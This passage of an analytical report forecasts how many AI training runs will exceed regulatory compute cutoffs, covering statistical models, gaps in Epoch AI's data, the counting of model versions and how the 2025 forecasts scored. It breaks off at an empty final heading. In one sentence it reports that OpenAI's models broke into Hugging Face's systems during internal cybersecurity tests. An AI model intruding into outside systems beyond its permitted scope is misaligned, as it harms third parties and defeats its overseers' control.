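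On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a further delay. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei nevertheless calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

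This delay probably doesn't change the number of runs finished in 2026, since a large run that began in November would have ended in 2027 anyway. But it could affect which other models pass a relative cutoff. If Nesov's guess is right, the run will use three times as much compute as Grok 4, and a one-tenth cutoff will rise from 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP when it finishes. The delay gives other developers at least six more weeks for a run between those sizes to qualify.

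Coordinated delays are a larger risk to a forecast than a delay by one developer. In the earlier example, the expected count for the year falls from 12 to 11.8 if one of the six developers postpones all its runs by six weeks, and to 10.6 if all six do. Coordinated delays may become more common. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention. Developers can still use their compute during a delay, however. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might use the time to further train models it has already pretrained, which could increase the number of models above a cutoff.

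### Self-exciting processes

A shared rate makes runs cluster because they have a common cause. In a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, each event itself makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

where λ₀ is a background rate, t₁, t₂ and so on are the dates of earlier events, and φ describes how much each one raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The branching ratio η is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. If η is below 1, the long-run average rate is λ₀/(1 − η), and over long periods the ratio of variance to mean is

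1/(1 − η)²

For example, with a background rate of 10.5 runs a year and η = 0.3, developers finish 15 runs a year on average, and the variance is about twice the mean. At η = 0.5, the variance is four times the mean. At η = 1 or above, the process has no stable average, because each run triggers at least one more on average.

Annual counts can't distinguish a self-exciting process from a shared random rate, since both can produce the same overdispersion. Exact dates help more, because the two causes of clustering predict different timing. If rivals are imitating each other, runs should follow an earlier run by about the time a rival needs to respond. If chip supply is the cause, runs should follow chip deliveries, and no earlier run is needed to trigger them. An analyst who fits a Hawkes process also has to let the baseline rate λ₀ follow the growth trend, or they would attribute some of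 the ordinary growth in runs to imitation.

The 14 waits between record-setting runs allow a crude check for self-excitation, which produces many short waits and a few long ones and so raises their coefficient of variation above 1. Their coefficient is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.25, so they show no sign of clustering. But the check would miss most imitation, because a run that copies the size of the current record doesn't usually set a new one.

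### The dispersion test

For 2020 to 2023, Kumar and Manning counted 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within one order of magnitude of each year's largest. The dispersion test compares the spread of these counts with the spread expected from a Poisson process with a constant rate. The mean is 13.25, and the squared differences from it add up to 84.75. Dividing this sum by the mean gives the test statistic, 6.4.

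For a Poisson process, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of years. Independent runs at a constant rate would give counts at least this uneven (a value of 6.4 or more) about 9% of the time. Each year's largest run always qualifies, so only the number of other qualifying runs can vary. Leaving that run out of each year's count raises the statistic to 6.9 and lowers the probability to 7%.

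The sample variance is 28.25, or 2.1 times the mean. If the overdispersion were real and came entirely from self-excitation, η would be about 0.3. But with only four counts, the estimated ratio of variance to mean is very imprecise. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.7, which would mean the counts are more regular than a Poisson process, to about 30.

The test also has little chance of detecting moderate overdispersion. If the true variance were twice the mean, four years of data would give a result significant at the 5% level only about 27% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 26 years of data, and the rate would almost certainly change over that period.

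A relative cutoff also adds variation to the counts, even if the runs are independent, because one unusually large run excludes many others. In the exponential-tail model, independent runs with a mean count of 13.25 would have a variance of about 162, nearly six times the observed variance. Given the same four-year total, the model would produce counts as even as these only about 7% of the time. The observed variance is therefore between those predicted by a constant Poisson process and the exponential-tail model, and neither difference is large enough to rule out either model.

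In the budget model, the variation comes from L, which applies to a whole year and so acts as a shared random rate. An error in the estimated size of the year's largest run has a similar effect.

A fixed cutoff avoids the problem of a moving standard, but the yearly counts above it have a strong trend. Kumar and Manning's data contain models above 10^24 FLOP in only three years. Fitting a growth curve to those three counts takes at least two parameters, which leaves at most one degree of freedom for testing dispersion.

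### Developers who stop just below a cutoff

A developer may choose a slightly smaller run to avoid a law's requirements. Kumar and Manning also mention that developers could instead avoid releasing models that the rules would cover. Those training runs would still take place, but a count of released models would not include them.

If many developers chose smaller runs to stay under the cutoff, the data would show bunching, an excess of runs just below the cutoff and a shortage just above it. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes around tax thresholds. They fit a smooth curve to the data on either side of the region around the threshold, then compare the actual numbers in that region with the curve. For training runs, the natural scale is the logarithm of compute. The excess should appear only after developers expect the law, and it should move if legislators change the cutoff.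 Without those checks, an excess that arose because many developers used the same size of computing cluster could be mistaken for avoidance.

At k = 1 and L = 0.158, the budget model predicts 4.4 runs a year between half the cutoff and the cutoff, and another 4.4 between the cutoff and twice the cutoff. If half of the runs in the upper band shrank to just below the cutoff, the expected numbers would be 6.6 below and 2.2 above. A split of seven to two in one year would be weak evidence of such bunching, because a split at least that uneven in the same direction has a 9% chance without it. After three years, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 without bunching would be about one in 200.

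This calculation assumes exact compute figures, but the public estimates are much less precise. A threefold error could move a run from just below the cutoff to well above twice its level and hide the pattern completely. Epoch AI's probable range for Claude Opus 4, for example, covers both bands around California's cutoff. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is even less suitable for testing at the EU's cutoff, because it leaves out the models just below. The list also ends in mid-2025, before either the EU or the California law imposed any duties on developers.

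A more recent disclosure doesn't provide the missing evidence. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some used far less, so the models need not lie just below the cutoff. McCandlish attributed many recent gains in capability to improved algorithms.

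The incentive to avoid California's cutoff is also fairly weak. Under the California Department of Technology's published definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP. It keeps that status even if its next model is smaller. Developers that exceed the cutoff but fall below the law's revenue threshold need to publish only a high-level transparency report, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

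Even strong avoidance would have a modest effect on the count. If developers shrank half of the runs in the upper band to below the cutoff, the annual count above it would fall by 2.2. That is 13% of the runs above 10^26 FLOP that the budget formula gives for 2026, and 7% for 2028. The percentage falls because a growing share of runs far exceeds the cutoff, and a developer can't reduce those below it without falling behind its rivals.

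### Legislators who move the cutoff

A change in the law could affect the count much more. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's 10^26 cutoff "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework for companies that develop models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capabilities test may eventually make more sense, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

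An incident in 2026 strengthened the case for a lower cutoff. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the 10^26 cutoff for this and says that a cutoff of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

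California's Department of Technology accepted comments on the law's definitions until 1 June 2026. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only recommend a new cutoff, which the legislature would have to adopt. Under the statute, the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but the statute doesn't specify whether the cutoff should rise or fall. The legislature could have reason to raise it as the largest runs grow, or to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

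A separate state report in November 2026 covers broader powers. Its recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards for every company would make the compute cutoff less important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

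The forecasting models predict different effects from a tenfold lower cutoff. At k = 1, the budget model adds about 15 runs to the annual count, whereas an exponential tail multiplies the count by 3.6 if β is 1.8. The budget figure is the better estimate here because 10^25 FLOP is a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and probably lies below the exponential part of the tail.

If a lower cutoff also applied to models already on the market, the number of models covered would rise all at once. Based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, lowering California's cutoff by a factor of ten would add 53 models to the 24 already above it, while raising it by a factor of ten would remove 22 of those 24. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exclude some of the 53 added models.

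An average of these outcomes would match none of them, so a forecaster should give a separate count for each plausible cutoff. The chance of a change may also depend on the count. Kumar and Manning suggest that if the rules cover too many models, governments could narrow them. This makes the highest forecasts for a fixed cutoff less reliable as forecasts of how many models the law will cover.

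## What the training-run data leave out

Nearly all the observed counts above come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. To test a forecast properly, an analyst would need a list of every run finished in a given period, with each run listed once alongside its date and true size. The database omits many runs, includes others late, contains large errors in run size and handles multiple versions of one model inconsistently. The corrections below are this report's own calculations.

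Epoch AI's staff find models in papers, news coverage, benchmark rankings and developers' announcements. They add a model if reliable documentation shows that it exists, learns from data and has been trained. To count as notable, a model must also meet one of the tests in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*: more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, comparable historical significance or a high training cost. Staff can add other notable models at their discretion. The database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable and 1,429 have a figure for training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

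### Smaller runs are mostly missing

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. An analyst who counts only notable models with estimates therefore finds about a quarter of the known models above 10^23 FLOP.

Coverage is much better near the frontier, because the largest runs are expensive and usually produce models that perform well. The data therefore make compute look more concentrated in large runs than it is. As a result, the budget model overestimates the allocation exponent k and underestimates how many runs will exceed a cutoff far below the frontier.

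The usual correction weights each observed run by one divided by its chance of being in the data, so a run with a one-in-four chance counts as four. For example, suppose coverage is complete at the frontier and falls steadily on a logarithmic scale to 26% three orders of magnitude below it. An observed k of 1 then corresponds to a true k of about 0.8. The missing runs also add to total compute, so the largest run's share, L, falls from 0.16 to about 0.13. With the same largest run, the budget formula gives about 110 runs above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 instead of 48.

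This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of coverage. Epoch AI's 324 is a minimum, so the true weights could be larger. Coverage also differs between countries. When Epoch AI studied compute trends in China, it dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

The cost rule adds a bias that will grow over time. A model qualifies on cost if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars and at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model to date. If cost is proportional to compute, the 1% cutoff corresponds to about 1% of the largest run's compute. Once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, a run just above the EU's cutoff of 10^25 will no longer qualify on cost alone. If few such models qualify in other ways, the database's annual count above 10^25 could level off while the real number keeps rising.

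Some of the largest runs lack a compute figure too. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, eight of the 33 have no compute figure. Weighting doesn't help, because it relies on similar runs that do have figures. Statisticians would treat these eight as censored observations, because we know they exceed 10^25 FLOP but not by how much. They belong in the count above 10^25 but add nothing to an estimate of the tail scale β. They also can't set a record in the data, so the long pause in records since Grok 4 could be partly due to missing estimates.

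### Recent years look thin

Epoch AI aims to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and models that become notable only through citations may take years. The most recent years are therefore the least complete, and a chart of annual counts tends to bend downwards at the end even if the real number is rising.

Three editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index, all using Epoch AI's data, show how large the revisions can be. The table gives the number of notable models for each release year. The first column comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and the second from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

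| Release year | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models appeared to fall by 42% in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the fall, but warned that Epoch AI might have overlooked some releases. A year later, the fall had shrunk to 18%. Epoch AI noticed the same pattern in its own database. The decline began in an earlier year in a year-old copy than in the current version, whereas a real decline would have begun in the same year in both.

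Statisticians call this problem right truncation. A model appears in the data only if the delay between its release and its entry is shorter than the time since its release. Let F(d) be the probability that Epoch AI adds a model within a time d of its release. If n models came out a time d ago, the database should contain about n × F(d) of them, so the corrected count is the observed count divided by F(d).

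Recently released models with long delays are not yet in the database, so it would be a mistake to estimate F from the average delay of those that are. Suppose delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months. Only 39% of the models released six months ago would be in the database, and the average delay of that 39% would be under three months. An analyst who used that average as the mean delay for all models would wrongly conclude that the data were nearly complete.

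A safer method uses older releases to measure how much each year's total grew from one snapshot to the next. The combined total for 2023 and 2024 grew by a factor of 1.35 between each year's first and second appearances in the AI Index. The total for 2023 grew by a further factor of 1.13 in the next edition, and the total for 2022 grew by a factor of 1.06 a year after that. Applying all three factors to 2025 raises its count from 95 to 154, and applying the last two to 2024 raises its count from 98 to 118, which changes an apparent 3% fall between the two years into a 31% rise.

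The corrected figure is very uncertain. The first factor was 1.18 for 2023 and 1.61 for 2024, which would give 134 or 183 models for 2025. The revisions may reflect changes in the rules as well as delay. Epoch AI's main database page describes a highly cited model as one with over 1,000 citations, but the current documentation puts the threshold at 5,000. The 2026 edition also has two versions of the 2025 data. Its full chapter gives 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while the web summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. A later snapshot could explain the difference, but Stanford HAI gives no reason.

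The delay correction should also depend on the size of the run. Applying a factor of 1.35 to the largest runs would overcorrect, since Epoch AI adds those quickly. The count of 2024 models above 10^25 FLOP fell from about 20 in earlier data to 17 on the mid-2025 list, because better estimates or stricter counting removed some models. The database's documented fields don't include a date of entry, so an analyst who wants F for each size has to compare old copies of the database.

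The database's dates also cause a problem for renewal models, which depend on the waits between runs. The dates mark when a model was published or released, not when training ended. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. Two runs with only a year recorded therefore appear to have come out on the same day or a whole number of years apart. An analyst can avoid this by using annual counts or by leaving out such entries when calculating waits.

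### Runs that developers never release

The delay correction accounts only for models that will eventually appear in the data. If a developer finishes a run and never reveals it, it will never enter the data. F(d) then levels off below 1, but the models that do appear give no information about how far below.

Epoch AI thinks the public probably knows about the largest models of any given time, while smaller ones may stay secret. Denain and Wu estimate that about nine tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to something other than final runs of released models, so there could have been many unreleased runs. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction of that remainder went to such runs. If it was a tenth, and the runs were the same size and cost as the released ones, OpenAI would have finished nearly twice as many large runs as the public record shows.

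Unsuccessful runs are especially easy to miss. To find models above 10^25 FLOP from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores at least matched the lowest among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This search would miss a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that scored below all three. But large developers sometimes announce a model before they finish training it. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was on the mid-2025 list, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while it was still in training.

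A forecaster can allow for hidden runs only by using information from outside the database, such as company disclosures or reports to regulators. Whether this is worth doing depends on the law. A regulator that examines only released models doesn't need a count of hidden runs, but under California's law a developer can become a frontier developer by training a model it never releases.

### Errors in the compute estimates

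When a developer doesn't report training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations. For a typical language model, the count is about six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Another method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, the two methods give 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) describes similar architecture-based and hardware-based approaches in an annex to its guidelines for developers.

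Many frontier developers publish too little for either method. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades its figures as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively in each direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because both the hardware and the training time come from second-hand reports. Taken literally, that grade gives GPT-4 an interval from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with an upper end above the estimate for Grok 4.

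For some language models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models of known size to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. In Epoch AI's tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

In two of the tests, the method put a model above the EU's cutoff when its actual training compute was below it. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24, it gave 2.0 × 10^25. None of the published examples had the opposite error.

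A few examples prove little, but where smaller runs outnumber larger ones, errors should move more runs above the cutoff than below it, because more runs are just below the cutoff than just above it. Astronomers call this effect Eddington bias, and it also inflates counts of stars above a given brightness.

For an exponential tail, the size of the bias has a simple formula. Suppose that the error in ln C follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected count above a cutoff is then too high by a factor of

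e^(σ²/(2β²))

An average absolute error of a factor of 2.2 is ln 2.2, or 0.79 natural-log units. If the errors are normally distributed, their σ is 0.99. At β = 1.8, the count is then too high by a factor of e^(0.98/6.48), or about 16%. The bias grows quickly as the tail gets steeper, from 6% at β = 3.0 to 40% at β = 1.2 and 114% at β = 0.8.

The calculation assumes that every run has an error of this size. If half the runs had exact figures, the bias at β = 1.8 would be 8%. The calculation also assumes that the tail is exponential for some distance on both sides of the cutoff. In the budget model with k = 1, runs are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, so at a cutoff well below the frontier, errors move about as many runs above the cutoff as below it, and there is no bias.

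A percentage bias affects the growth rate of the count only if it changes over time. If developers disclose less each year and Epoch AI has to infer more of the figures, the count will seem to grow slightly faster than it really does. Inferred figures can also become too high over time, because better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro partly for this reason. The figure can instead be too low for a model that used its compute inefficiently. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models, according to Transformer, so its scores would probably have led to an underestimate.

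An analyst can correct the count by adding up each run's probability of exceeding the cutoff, instead of counting each run as in or out. In an exponential tail, the most likely true size is below the estimate by σ²/β on the natural-log scale, which here is a factor of 1.7. GPT-4o, at an inferred 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then has a 79% chance of exceeding 10^25, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, at an inferred 1.6 × 10^25, has a 47% chance. Both probabilities would be higher if they took into account what analysts know about the companies' resources.

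The same approach has to include models just below the cutoff. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but labels only nine of the estimates high-precision. It also names 22 models that it believes are below the cutoff but can't rule out. The true number could therefore be anywhere from nine to 55, although either extreme would require nearly all the errors to be in the same direction. If each of the 22 has a one-in-five chance of being above the cutoff, and each of the 24 less certain models on the list has a one-in-five chance of being below it, the expected total is 32.6.

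Six of the 25 listed models with compute figures are very close to the cutoff, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less. Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because Epoch AI adjusted its estimate. The developer said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But it outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much.

### A false record changes later counts

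An error in one run's size changes the count by at most one under a fixed cutoff, but under a relative cutoff, an error in the largest run's size moves the cutoff for every later run until another run exceeds the mistaken estimate. Epoch AI is also more likely to have overestimated the run with the highest estimate than a typical run, because an overestimate can itself put a run at the top.

If the compute estimate for the record run is too high by a factor of 2.2, the number of later runs that appear to be within one order of magnitude of the frontier falls by 35% in an exponential tail with β = 1.8, and by 34% in the budget model with k = 1. A frontier that grows 4.6-fold a year reaches the overestimated value in about six months. The estimates for the AlphaGo systems of 2017 were more than a hundred times too high, so they could distort counts defined relative to the frontier for years.

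Even a modest disagreement about one model's training compute can change how many models exceed a cutoff. Epoch AI has given two figures for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cutoff is one-tenth of Grok-3's compute, all 14 of the 2024 models with compute estimates fall below it on the higher figure, but four (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus and Llama 3.1-405B) stay above it on the lower one.

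An analyst can address this problem by simulating many possible histories, drawing each run's true size from its interval and recalculating the records and cutoffs each time. Weighting individual runs doesn't solve it, because all the later comparisons share the same error. A simpler check is to use ranks, as Epoch AI does when it marks a model as a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute on its release date. A false record takes up only one of the five places, however large the error.

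### What counts as one run

Developers make several models from one pretraining run through reinforcement learning, continued pretraining, fine-tuning for conversation, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and its later versions once, but its database can include several models from the same family. Epoch AI prefers to include the version that used the most compute and can add others that are notable in their own right. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP leaves out variants of Llama 3.1-405B but includes o1 and o3, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one pretraining run up to three times.

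These choices particularly affect record counts. Epoch AI adds the base model's compute to the total for any model built on it, so further training of the current record-holder always sets a new record, however small the addition. Google's Minerva, which was built on PaLM, set a record this way in 2022 with only 8% more compute than PaLM. Such small steps also lower the average jump between records and therefore the estimate of β.

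Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies an existing model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this level. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives absolute figures, which a company could apply without knowing the original model's compute. These are one third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and one third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk.

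The test determines when a company that changes somebody else's model takes on legal duties. It doesn't settle how to count several models that one developer makes from its own base, though an analyst can use the one-third fraction for that. By this measure, Minerva would not be a separate model.

The following invented family shows how much the rule matters. A developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it along with four others:

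- a chat model, made with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning
- a reasoning model, made from the base with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning
- an updated model, made from the base with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of continued pretraining
- a small model, distilled from the updated one with 6 × 10^24 FLOP

| Counting rule | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining run only | 1 | 0 |
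| One entry per family, at its largest total | 1 | 1 |
| Modified versions count if they used over a third of the base's compute | 3 | 2 |
| Every released model, with its base's compute included | 4 | 2 |
| Every released model, with the teacher's compute also added to the distilled model | 5 | 3 |

Counts based on different rules can also grow at different rates. If the average number of regulated versions per base model doubled in three years, a count of versions would grow 26% a year faster than a count of base models. The extra versions would arrive in clusters, which would widen the forecast interval.

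A forecaster can predict the number of base runs first and then multiply by the expected number of versions that the law would count separately. The database is of limited use for the second step. It names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries but records fine-tuning compute for only 260, so an analyst can't apply the one-third test to most of the modified models it contains.

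## How the forecasts have done since they were made

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, and Epoch AI published one in May. The first target date for both, the end of 2025, has passed. Developers have kept too many compute figures secret to score the forecasts exactly, but the known models are enough to judge some of the predictions. Counts and calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

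### Models above the two cutoffs

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. A later Epoch AI table, which includes models released as late as June 2026, has three more from the second half of 2025: Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26 FLOP), OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). These bring the total at the end of 2025 to 36. Epoch AI labels all three compute estimates speculative.

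The same table gives no compute figure for six other large models from those months: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Earlier models from the same developers exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so these six probably did too, which would bring the total to 42 models. This total excludes small versions such as GPT-5 mini. A count of separate pretraining runs would be lower if some of the six share a base model with each other or with a model on the list.

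The mid-2025 list had two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and adding Grok 4 raises the count to three. But the later table no longer gives a figure for Claude Opus 4, and excluding it leaves two models, both from xAI.

Counting the notifications that the EU AI Act requires from developers would give a different number. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate models available only in other jurisdictions. They add that the Act may not cover video generators or models already on the market in August 2025. Three of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list generate video, and all the released models on it came out before that August. An official EU count could therefore be far below the forecast even if the forecast of training runs were correct.

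### Scores for the end of 2025

| Forecast | Predicted | Models with estimates or on Epoch AI's list | With the six likely additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 36 | 42 |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 2 or 3 | Unknown |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 2 or 3 | Unknown |

Kumar and Manning did well at the EU's cutoff. Their medians imply 22 new models in 2025, and the actual number is probably 21, with 12 from the first half of the year and nine from the second.

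But this was an easy test. About 30 models above 10^25 FLOP already existed when Kumar and Manning published, so two more were enough to reach the lower end of their interval. A much simpler forecast would have done just as well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (updated September 2025) reports that developers announced roughly two models above this cutoff every month during 2024. At that pace, the 33 models that existed in mid-2025 would grow to 45 by December, which is Kumar and Manning's median.

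If the annual count stayed constant, the totals would be 69, 93 and 117 at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028, all inside Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals. Their main finding is that the annual count rises every year, but a constant count could fit every interval they gave for this cutoff.

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high. Kumar and Manning's interval starts at three, so the known count is either just inside it or just below it. Eleven large models from 2025 have no compute figure, five on the mid-2025 list and six in the later table. If four of the eleven used more than 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median would be right. For Epoch AI's forecast of 10 to be right, seven would have to exceed that cutoff. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two of OpenAI's biggest projects of the year, each used about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

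Epoch AI described its target in two ways, which affects the forecast's score. In its summary, it says the counts are based on notable models whose training compute it can estimate. Under that definition, the forecast was at least three times too high. Elsewhere, it defines the target as all models with a new training run above the cutoff that would qualify for the database. Under that definition, some of the eleven could count, and the error may be smaller.

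The budget model also fits the mix of model sizes in 2025 poorly. If 21 new models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and three exceeded 10^26, the ratio is 7. With k at 1 and Grok 4 as the largest run, the budget formula gives a ratio of 2.4 for any L. An exponential tail gives a ratio of 7 when β is about 1.2. Four hidden models above 10^26 would reduce the ratio to 3, so this is weak evidence against the budget model until developers disclose more.

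Both forecasts for runs near the frontier are consistent with the data so far. The cutoff, one tenth of Grok 4's compute, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models from 2025 have estimates above it, and a seventh, Claude Sonnet 4, is exactly at it. That agrees with the six or seven implied by Epoch AI's trend and is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 7 to 25. If all eleven models without compute estimates also qualified, the count would be 18, still within Kumar and Manning's range.

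In an older projection, Epoch AI expected the top models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 did so in February 2025, less than two months late. Epoch also projected that by 2026 the top models would use more than 1,000 times the compute of a 10^24 FLOP model, which means more than 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but their interval starts at zero.

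### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic stated that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to 凤凰网, these include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社, carries the same statement. A LessWrong post by backslashN traces the statement to the article in which Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. backslashN adds that, according to a later clarification, the compute totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. This makes them roughly comparable with totals under California's definition.

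Anthropic did not name the models or give figures for them. The statement doesn't cover unreleased models, models from earlier years or other developers. Anthropic's 2026 models include Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and 5, and Fable 5 and 5.2. If those nine were the full list, up to four of them could have exceeded the 10^26 FLOP cutoff and "most" would still be accurate.

Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, being above the cutoff. Nesov puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, below it. On this reading, Anthropic released three of the nine models above the cutoff in 2026. If Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, as Nesov guesses, those three came from only two base runs.

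Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that customers spent most on, may be below California's cutoff. Willison (2026) reproduces billing data from the card company Ramp, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 and Fable 5 for 8%.

McCandlish, who made the statement for Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Nesov, for example, had guessed that the Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly by working back from the profit margin on running the models. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov changed these to about 450 billion and 60. At six operations per parameter per token, the new figures give 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the original guess.

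Epoch AI's published figures conflict less with the disclosure, mainly because Epoch AI has been cautious. The later table gives no estimates for the 2026 Claude models, and Epoch AI's earlier range for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, allowed for a value below the cutoff. An earlier statement from Anthropic also fits Epoch AI's figures. In a March 2025 message quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its successors could use almost three times as much training compute and still be under 10^26.

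### What the disclosure changes

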